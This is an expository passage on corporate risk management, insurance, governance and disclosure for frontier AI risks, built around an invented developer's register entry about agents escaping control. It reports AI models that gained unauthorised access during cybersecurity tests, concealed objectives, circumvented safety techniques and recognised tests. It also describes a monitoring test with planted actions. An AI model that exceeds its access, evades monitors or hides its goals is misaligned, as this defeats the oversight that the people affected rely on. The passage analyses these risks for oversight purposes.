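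Scenario exercises, which Schuett lists among the tools for finding risks, can expose problems that are cheaper to fix. In the developer's exercise, an engineer on duty at 3 a.m. on a Saturday sees an agent running on a hospital's computers. Only Osei can shut down all the agents. Reaching him takes 95 minutes, but the agent spreads in 20 minutes. Afterwards, the company lets any engineer on duty order the shutdown and sets aside $3 million a year to cover work lost to false alarms.

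### Short horizons and pay

A budget covers one year and a business plan perhaps three to five. If the event in entry 31 has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, a manager who ignores it for three years has a 99.7% chance of leaving before it happens, and will have recorded lower costs than a more careful colleague. Risks that build up slowly, such as people losing control over decisions, may not fit into a business plan.

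Pay often makes this worse. Critics of the three-lines model argue that companies have historically rewarded front-line managers for profit when it conflicted with safety. Suppose the developer's chief executive can earn a $10 million bonus, 80% of it for revenue and 20% for safety. Skipping the safety work would cost the chief executive $2 million. If doing the work would cause a three-month delay that cuts the revenue bonus by $4 million, the chief executive would earn $2 million more by skipping it.

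The developer could hold back half of the bonus, $5 million, for five years and cancel it after a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the chance of losing the money is only about 0.5%, so the expected penalty is $25,000. The threat of losing deferred pay therefore does very little to prevent rare accidents, although it works for frequent ones.

Bonuses work better when they reward work that somebody can check now. Hale's team could score whether staff ran the tests on time, fixed the faults they found and reported problems promptly. The score would multiply the whole bonus, so a zero for safety would mean no bonus. The score shouldn't depend on having few incidents, because people would then hide them. Campos and colleagues warn that incentives to report good news at each level of management can filter out bad news. If each of four levels passed on 70% of the bad news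 it received, about a quarter would reach the chief executive.

Osei's bonus needs the same change. It currently depends on how much research the agents complete, so he has a strong incentive to give them more access.

### Reviews before the yearly date

Models can change too quickly for a yearly review. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* reported in 2024 that 62% of its expert panel disagreed that organisations were expanding their risk management enough, and many blamed the speed of the technology. If the developer doubled its agents every four months, it would have eight times as many by the next annual review.

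Some developers now review risks more often. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, and Google DeepMind reassesses a model when a later version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance". Google DeepMind's approach is safer when progress comes in jumps, though someone has to decide which changes count as meaningful.

Entry 31 keeps its review date of 1 March 2027, but any of these events brings it forward:

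- Staff are about to start using a more capable model.
- The number of agents has doubled since the last review.
- Agents attempt more than 40 forbidden actions in a week, or the number halves and nobody can explain why.
- Another company reports that an agent escaped its control.
- One of the entry's assumptions fails, for instance because agents can now alter their own logs.
- Osei changes jobs.

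Agents get no new access until the review is finished. Ferrer's staff watch for these events because Osei would lose out by noticing one.

### What each treatment protects

The four standard treatments can look interchangeable in a register because the owner can fill in the response field with any of them. We can compare them using a milder outcome of entry 31. The developer's four-step estimate implies a 0.3% chance each year that an agent spreads to outside computers but does less than $1 trillion of damage. Suppose this outcome causes $10 billion of damage, and courts make the developer pay all of it.

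| Treatment | Cost a year | Expected company loss | Expected outside harm, before compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk | Nothing | $30 million | $30 million |
| Transfer $2 billion of it to an insurer | $10 million | $24 million | $30 million |
| Reduce it with both measures | $50 million | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Avoid it by cutting agents off from outside networks | $400 million in lost work | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

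As in the earlier example of the power cut, insurance reduces only the company's loss. Accepting the risk closes the entry in the risk register but reduces no one's loss. Like insurance, a clause that makes customers liable for an agent's mistakes would only change who bears the loss.

In the $1 trillion outcome, insurance wouldn't protect the owners. The insurer's $2 billion would go to the victims, and the company would still be bankrupt. Limited liability would leave the victims with most of the remaining cost, and nobody at the company would have had to buy or record that transfer.

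Insurance can still help outsiders by paying compensation that a bankrupt company might be unable to pay, and an insurer can refuse to cover a company that takes too few precautions. The developer therefore allows insurance alongside other measures, but if an entry involves serious harm to outsiders, its owner needs the board committee's written consent to rely only on transferring or accepting the risk.

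### What insurers cover and exclude

Until recently, ordinary business policies often covered losses from AI simply because nothing in them said otherwise. Lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms in the US and has nothing to do with the ISO behind ISO 31000, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI:

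| Form | What it excludes if generative AI gave rise to it |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

The forms apply to commercial general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures other people or damages their property. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that by April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had filed to use them or their own equivalents. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year.

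Those records don't show how many customers have lost cover. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) expected wider use to follow the filings. In September, most insurers' wording still did not mention AI and the market had no clear standard, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Businesses that lose cover may struggle to replace it. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that no "admitted" product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, was available as a substitute.

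A deployer such as the invented bank should therefore check its insurance policies before it writes "transfer" in its risk register, because an entry that was accurate in 2025 may describe cover the bank no longer has.

Insurers have understandable reasons to hesitate. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which could pass thousands of faulty products before anyone noticed and lead to thousands of claims at once. EconoFact adds that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents to help them predict losses.

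Frontier developers have a larger version of the problem. OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to a newspaper report relayed by Insurance Journal (2025), though one source said the true figure was much lower. $300 million is 0.03% of the cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe. OpenAI had also considered putting investors' money into a captive, an insurance company that it would own. A captive spreads the cost over time but keeps the risk with the owner. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

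*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government interventions to revive the AI insurance market, mainly so that a lack of insurance doesn't hold back the use of AI. However, cheaper insurance could increase harm to third parties if companies used more AI without taking more care.

Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes that frontier AI companies insure each other through a jointly owned insurer that would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Because each member would lose money when another was careless, this form of risk transfer could also reduce harm. The members would still have to resist setting themselves lenient standards, and their combined funds couldn't cover the worst outcomes.

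### Directors' duties and public benefit corporations

Company law partly determines whether a board may spend $44 million to save its shareholders $12.5 million. In an ordinary company in Delaware, where many large US firms are registered, directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. But courts there rarely second-guess an informed decision made in good faith, so directors can pay for the stronger reviewing model if they can connect it to the company's long-term interests. They must also make a good-faith effort to have serious risks reported to them.

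Lawyers already advise ordinary boards to consider more than the company's own losses. *AI Safety*, by Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, includes harm to people and to the wider financial system among the risks that directors should consider. When a risk is high, they suggest asking whether an AI system is the best approach. The bank's directors could ask Ruth Adler this about the agent that screens its payments.

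A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. In Delaware, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. They could openly justify the reviewing model as protection for outsiders. If they refused to buy it, only shareholders with a large enough stake could sue over how they had balanced these interests, so the hospitals in entry 31 could not. The legal form mostly gives directors permission to protect outsiders, and its effect depends on who chooses the directors.

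Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, has an unusual governance structure in which its Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint up to a majority of the board. Anthropic lists four trustees, including Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The trustees hold no shares in the company, advise its leaders on critical decisions, and choose their own successors in consultation with the company.

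The case for the trust is that people who gain nothing from a release help choose those who oversee it. The trustees also receive Anthropic's risk reports. But the trustees' power is indirect. The AI Safety Index found it unclear whether the board or the trust could veto an ordinary decision based on a risk report, and large majorities of stockholders can change the arrangement.

The record so far is ambiguous. The trust was in place in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. It was also in place in November, when the company delayed training its next model, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* The delay counts in the trust's favour only if the trustees or the directors they chose helped cause it.

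OpenAI relies on a non-profit instead. Since October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the foundation's committee can reverse release decisions. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and OpenAI gave up that part of the plan in May 2025. This is good evidence that the structure gives outsiders some leverage, because an ordinary company has no non-profit for them to defend.

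But the foundation also held shares worth about $130 billion after the reorganisation. If a delayed release reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the foundation would lose roughly $13 billion that it could have spent on charity. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, it therefore has a financial reason to oppose a delay.

A company can also give up a special legal form. xAI became a Nevada benefit corporation in April 2023 and quietly dropped the status in May 2024, but a year later it still claimed in court to be one. The invented developer, an ordinary company, could write its 0.05% limit into its charter and require a shareholder vote to raise it, so that managers couldn't raise it on their own to meet a release date.

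## Reporting to investors and checking from outside

The hypothetical developer's directors can read every field of entry 31, but its shareholders can read only what the company publishes. The same is true for the managers of a hospital whose computers an agent might take over. Most large companies publish very little about the AI risks they face or create.

### What 200 large companies acknowledged

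The broadest evidence comes from *Unmitigated?*, in which Saeri and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group, examined public documents from 200 listed companies. They took the 100 largest in the world by market value on 15 December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from the next 900. They then worked in four stages:

1. They searched each company's website, retrieved its latest annual report and used AI agents to look for anything they had missed. A language model screened almost 14,000 search results, but a person decided which documents to keep. They ended up with 539.
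2. They searched these documents for 165 terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "deepfake", and extracted about 7,000 passages.
3. A language model marked which of the 24 risk types in the MIT repository, if any, each passage acknowledged.
4. A person went through the evidence for every company and every risk and made the final decision.

In June 2026 they also invited the companies to correct the record. The invitation reached 173 of them, and 16 responded.

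A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it didn't describe a response. For example, Intel wrote that generative AI may amplify biases in the data it learns from, which counted as acknowledging discrimination. A general mention of "privacy concerns" with no link to AI didn't count.

Of the largest 100 companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, and the group acknowledged an average of 2.9 of the 24 risks. About 65% of the smaller companies in the sample acknowledged none. Companies of that size make up nine-tenths of the largest 1,000, so the estimate for all 1,000 is 62%, with a 95% interval of 54% to 70%.

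The table shows the five risks that companies acknowledged most often and the other risks that experts in the Delphi study judged most severe. It also includes AI misalignment, the risk type closest to entry 31.

| Risk | Largest 100 | Largest 1,000 (estimate) | Among the five most severe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% | Yes |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% | No |
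| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% | No |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 10.6% | No |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% | Yes |
| AI misalignment | 2% | 0.2% | No |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0.9% | Yes |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0% | Yes |

The rank correlation between how severe experts judged a risk to be and how often companies acknowledged it was −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.28. A value close to 1 would mean that companies most often acknowledged the risks experts judged worst. The interval rules out a strong positive relationship, but it isn't evidence that companies avoid the worst risks in particular.

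Saeri and colleagues cite earlier research which found that companies free to choose what they report will disclose threats to their own finances and neglect costs that fall on others. Their results fit this quite well. The only severe risk that many companies acknowledged was weapons and cyberattacks, and cyberattacks hit companies directly. Discrimination harms outsiders, but they can sue the company over it. Power centralisation may cost a company nothing and might even benefit it.

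Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts had rated their sector as more vulnerable to it. Each extra point on the experts' five-point scale raised the probability by 7.4 percentage points. But even companies in sectors rated "extremely vulnerable" to a risk left it out 77% of the time. Companies whose role, in the experts' judgement, gave them more responsibility for a risk were no more likely to acknowledge it.

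### How much silence tells an outsider

Thirteen of the largest 100 companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of them (85%) acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, and no other company among the 100 did. Because the group is small, one more company would have raised the misalignment figure from 15% to 23%.

The 15% may also understate what these developers have written, because the researchers excluded model cards, the documents that developers publish about individual models. They wanted to study how companies govern AI as a whole. A model card is a natural place to discuss misaligned behaviour, but a shareholder who reads the annual report and the company's AI principles would probably never see one.

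The sample included only listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The results describe large companies, most of which are deployers, and don't show what the leading frontier developers disclose.

Acknowledging a risk is an imperfect sign of managing it. The invented developer could test its reviewing model every week and publish nothing about the tests, while a less careful company could copy all 24 risk names into its annual report and do nothing more. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risk and 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three reported a measure without acknowledging any risk. Companies rarely linked a measure to a particular risk, so the researchers could not judge whether the measures were suitable.

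The percentages are also less precise than they look. When two people independently judged whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk, their agreement beyond chance was between 0.43 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect. The language model's judgements matched people's more closely than two people's judgements matched each other. Disagreements of this kind might move a figure by several points, but they couldn't account for the gap between 41% for discrimination and zero for power centralisation.

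### AI risk in annual reports

Companies listed in the US must describe the main risks to their business in an annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Saeri and colleagues, a 2025 study of these reports by Uberti-Bona Marin and others found that more companies were disclosing AI risks, but mostly legal and competitive ones. A committee that advises the SEC on behalf of investors described companies' AI disclosures as "uneven and inconsistent".

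When companies warn investors of "competitive" risk in their annual reports, they mean that they may adopt AI too slowly and lose customers to faster rivals. The experts worried about almost the opposite, that competition would lead companies to move too fast and release unsafe systems. A company that speeds up to keep its customers adds to the danger that worried the experts, which none of the largest 100 companies acknowledged.

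Other rules don't fill the gap. The EU's AI Act requires companies to give notices to people who use AI systems and technical documents to regulators, but not to report publicly on the AI risks they face or create. The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework is a voluntary international scheme. In its first round, 24 organisations submitted reports, which reviewers found high-level and hard to compare or verify. A second version, released in May 2026, has more structured questions, including some on systemic risk, but a company could still complete it without naming any AI risk it faces.

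### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering. The prospectus covers existential risk, which is unusual for a standard corporate document. Anthropic is one of the developers missing from the MIT sample.

The risk factors section of Anthropic's filing, which tells investors what could go wrong, fills 93 of 335 pages (about 28%), according to the Associated Press report *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX, which the report calls a rival, used 38 of more than 250 pages (at most 15%). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. But the section in the filing by Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, ran to 50,400 words, so length is weak evidence that a company takes extinction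 seriously.

Anthropic writes in its SEC filing that "concerns have been raised", by its own people and by outside researchers and regulators, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). The company thus tells investors that some people have this concern, but does not itself assert the danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, separately reports that Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

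*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a frequent commentator on AI, finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down the danger and tries to sound as normal as possible. Mills, however, calls the filing an unusually candid warning. Both can be right, because the filing is far franker than other companies' prospectuses but much milder than what Anthropic's chief executive has said elsewhere.

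The filing is most useful where Anthropic reports incidents that have already happened. Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. Even so, the incidents resemble the event in the invented entry 31. A company with such an entry would have to revisit its estimate of a 20% chance per year that an agent seriously exceeds its instructions.

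Anthropic also concedes that people have got around its safeguards before and may do so again. It adds that its models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". For a risk manager, this may be the most important admission in the document, because it warns that key control indicators may become less reliable as the danger grows, though few investors are likely to read the passage this way.

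### How harm to humanity becomes harm to the business

A company discloses risk factors so that investors know how they could lose money. It therefore has to describe each danger in terms of damage to the company, even if the damage to everyone else would be much worse. The table is based on the accounts by Ortutay and EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

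| What could happen | How the business could suffer |
|---|---|
| Models improve faster than Anthropic can develop safety measures | Safety incidents, regulatory intervention, harm to its reputation |
| Another developer's model causes a serious incident | Damage to the whole industry's reputation, public backlash, sweeping regulation |
| A severe AI incident harms customers and the public | Liability, regulatory costs, lost trust |
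| Anthropic delays, restricts or withholds a model for further safety tests | A weaker competitive position and damaged customer relationships |

The last row describes a safety measure, delaying a dangerous model. The delay protects outsiders, but it may cost shareholders money. Because risk is defined as an effect on the company's objectives, the delay belongs in the same list as the dangers it is meant to prevent. An investor who wanted Anthropic to minimise its risk factors could not tell from the list that a long delay might be good news.

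As mentioned earlier, Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough to cover a catastrophic incident. Victims might then go unpaid, but here too, only the cost to the company counts as a risk to the investment.

The passages these journalists quote give no probability of catastrophe, no limit on that probability, and no measured result at which Anthropic would stop. The November announcement that Anthropic had met its automated-research threshold is more useful to investors than many pages of general warnings, because Anthropic's policy attaches commitments to that threshold and outsiders can ask whether the company is keeping them.

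Companies have understandable reasons to omit probabilities from a prospectus. The developer's 0.1% is mostly guesswork, and investors who relied on it might sue if it proved wrong. Lawyers can defend "could" much more easily. The usual reply is that investors can cope with uncertain numbers, since companies regularly publish forecasts of revenue and of the size of lawsuits. A range, with an explanation of its basis, would be less misleading than "could", which covers everything from one in ten to one in a trillion.

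Outside harm can also belong in a document for investors, because many investors own small pieces of thousands of companies. A hypothetical pension fund that holds 0.1% of every listed company, including the $50 billion developer, has a $50 million stake in the developer. If the developer's agents did $1 trillion of damage and half of it fell on other listed companies, the fund would lose $500 million on those companies, ten times its stake in the developer. The fund therefore has a purely financial reason to ask about outside harm, but the risk factors cover only its $50 million stake.

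### Entry 31 for three kinds of reader

A company that keeps a proper register already has most of what a better report would need. If the invented developer sold shares, a lawyer might turn entry 31 into one sentence saying that the developer's agents could act outside their instructions and gain access to other parties' systems, exposing the company to lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. The next table, whose contents are all invented, compares that sentence with a fuller public report and with what the company might show a regulator or evaluator in confidence.

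| Field | Risk factor | Fuller public report | In confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Agents "could" access other systems | The scenario, from cause to result | Also past near misses |
| Outside harm | Only as a source of lawsuits | At least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage | The scenarios behind the figures |
| Likelihood of $1 trillion of harm | None | 0.01% to 1% a year, mostly from expert guesses | All four steps and who estimated them |
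| Limit | None | 0.05% a year | How the board divided its total limit |
| Measures | Safeguards that may fail | A reviewing model, separate networks, fast shutdown | How each one works |
| Control test | None | Caught 46 of 50 planted actions | The planted actions |

The main objection to the third column is that it would help attackers or rivals. That is a good reason to keep the planted actions secret, since a future model might learn them from the report, but not to omit the result of 46 out of 50. Saeri and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that a company can acknowledge that a weakness is relevant without describing its defences. They point to cybersecurity, where all US public companies must publicly describe how they manage the risk, while operators of critical infrastructure give regulators details in confidence.

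AI has few confidential channels of this kind. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and frontier developers in California must report critical safety incidents to a state agency. Most other large companies have nowhere to report a serious AI incident unless it also counts as a cybersecurity or IT failure.

For public reports, Saeri and colleagues propose three tiers. All large companies would report on a few common risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. They would also report on the risks that experts think their sector is vulnerable to, and on those they are responsible for because of their role in AI. The invented bank would report on cyberattacks because it is large, on fraud because it is a bank, and on interactions between AI agents because it deploys them. The last of these would cover Ruth Adler's entry on a purchased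 agent that blocks payments at several banks at once. Companies would also have to state which measure addresses which risk. This would take the bank almost no extra work, since its register already links the two.

The tiers have a weakness at the frontier because they depend on experts' judgements of who is responsible. For example, the companies best placed to report on power centralisation would be reporting on power they might gain themselves.

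### What an outside reviewer can add

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the same dangers in a very different way, for readers interested in safety. Its section on misaligned AI centres on eight numbered claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Other claims concern how far the company's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report then lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

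The headings use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" instead of percentages, so two readers could agree with a claim while having different probabilities in mind. But a reviewer can still challenge each claim separately, which nobody can do with a statement that people have raised concerns.

METR did so in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They put less weight on the company's safeguards or its alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples withheld from the public version also suggested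 to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

The reviewers' reason for agreeing that the risk is low matters more than the agreement itself. If the risk is low because safeguards work, it may stay low when a more capable model arrives, but if the models just can't do enough damage yet, that reason will stop holding as they improve. A reader who had only Anthropic's report could easily have missed the difference. The invented developer should note in entry 31 which of its own reasons would still hold for a more capable model. Its working figure includes a 25% chance that an agent spreads before staff can stop it, and a more capable agent might spread much faster.

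The value of such a review depends partly on its terms. Jurkovic and colleagues describe theirs as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback, and none altered their conclusions. That is a good sign for this review, but a company with the same powers might still block a less welcome one.

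METR had greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic shared extensive private data, but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence, but readers can't check most of the reasoning. This matters because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

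The harshest criticism concerns METR's independence from AI companies. Amodei proposed in September that developers give outside evaluators continuous access much like an employee's, and compared this to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because a bank can't send its supervisor away, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. METR takes no money from AI companies for its work, but it accepts valuable free use of their models for research. It acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that the shared research centre where it works hosts some of those people.

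Gyges wrote before METR published either review. The October review weakens the suggestion that METR would only provide cover, because METR found fault with Anthropic's evidence and its monitoring. But the review doesn't address the point about authority, since METR can publish a criticism but can't require Anthropic to fix anything, delay a model or hand over a document. In terms of the three-lines model, METR resembles an internal auditor with no board committee to report to. The developer could give an outside evaluator some of what METR lacks by signing a multi-year contract that the developer's managers can't cancel and having the evaluator report to the board's risk committee.

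Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that even a fully independent evaluator would have no standard against which to audit a company's claims, because the study of loss-of-control risk is too young. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the tests. Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", and wants the evidence about risk to be public so that a wider group of people can work out what the standard should be.

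Redaction does the most harm on this view. If METR could check Anthropic against an agreed standard, the public might need only the result, as with an audit of a company's accounts. Without a standard, other researchers most need the evidence and reasoning, some of which Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep private.

### The comparison with climate reporting

Saeri and colleagues hope that AI reporting will develop as climate reporting did. Companies first reported their emissions voluntarily and in inconsistent formats. Researchers collected and measured the reports, and in 2017 an international task force recommended a common framework, which regulators later built into mandatory standards. After Britain required listed companies to publish emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers, according to a 2021 study by Downar and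 others that Saeri and colleagues cite. The comparison with peers makes this better evidence than a fall over time alone.

For many AI risks, the hope is reasonable. The invented bank can count the legitimate payments its fraud agent blocks and compare its loan refusal rates for similar applicants from different groups. If every bank had to publish such figures in the same form, customers and regulators could compare them, and the worst performers would have a reason to improve. A standard list of risks would also make omissions visible. At present, a company that leaves power centralisation out of its report does not stand out among the largest 100.

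The comparison works much less well for catastrophic risks, first because they are harder to measure. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same at every company, and a power station emits the same amount whether or not anyone is measuring. Nobody has an equivalent unit for the risk of losing control of an AI system. The closest measure in entry 31 is the share of planted actions that the reviewing model catches, but one company's planted actions could be much harder to catch than another's.

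Emissions also add up across companies. If every company cuts its emissions by 8%, the total falls by 8%, and one careless company can undo only a little of that reduction. But a single careless frontier developer could account for most of the risk of an AI catastrophe, even if a thousand banks and retailers reported perfectly. The British rule applied to listed companies, so a similar rule for AI would have missed the unlisted developers absent from the MIT sample. Legislators can avoid that gap by basing the duty on what a company builds, as California has done for frontier developers.

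Another difference is that a factory that publishes its emissions reveals little that a rival could use, whereas Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might speed up other developers. A disclosure mandate for frontier AI would therefore need someone outside the company to decide which secrets are legitimate.

The size of the British effect also suggests that disclosure alone may not reduce risk enough. Suppose the invented developer had to publish its estimate for entry 31 and responded by cutting the risk by 8%, the same percentage as in the British case. Its chance of causing a catastrophe would fall from 0.1% to 0.092% a year, still almost twice the limit its board had set.
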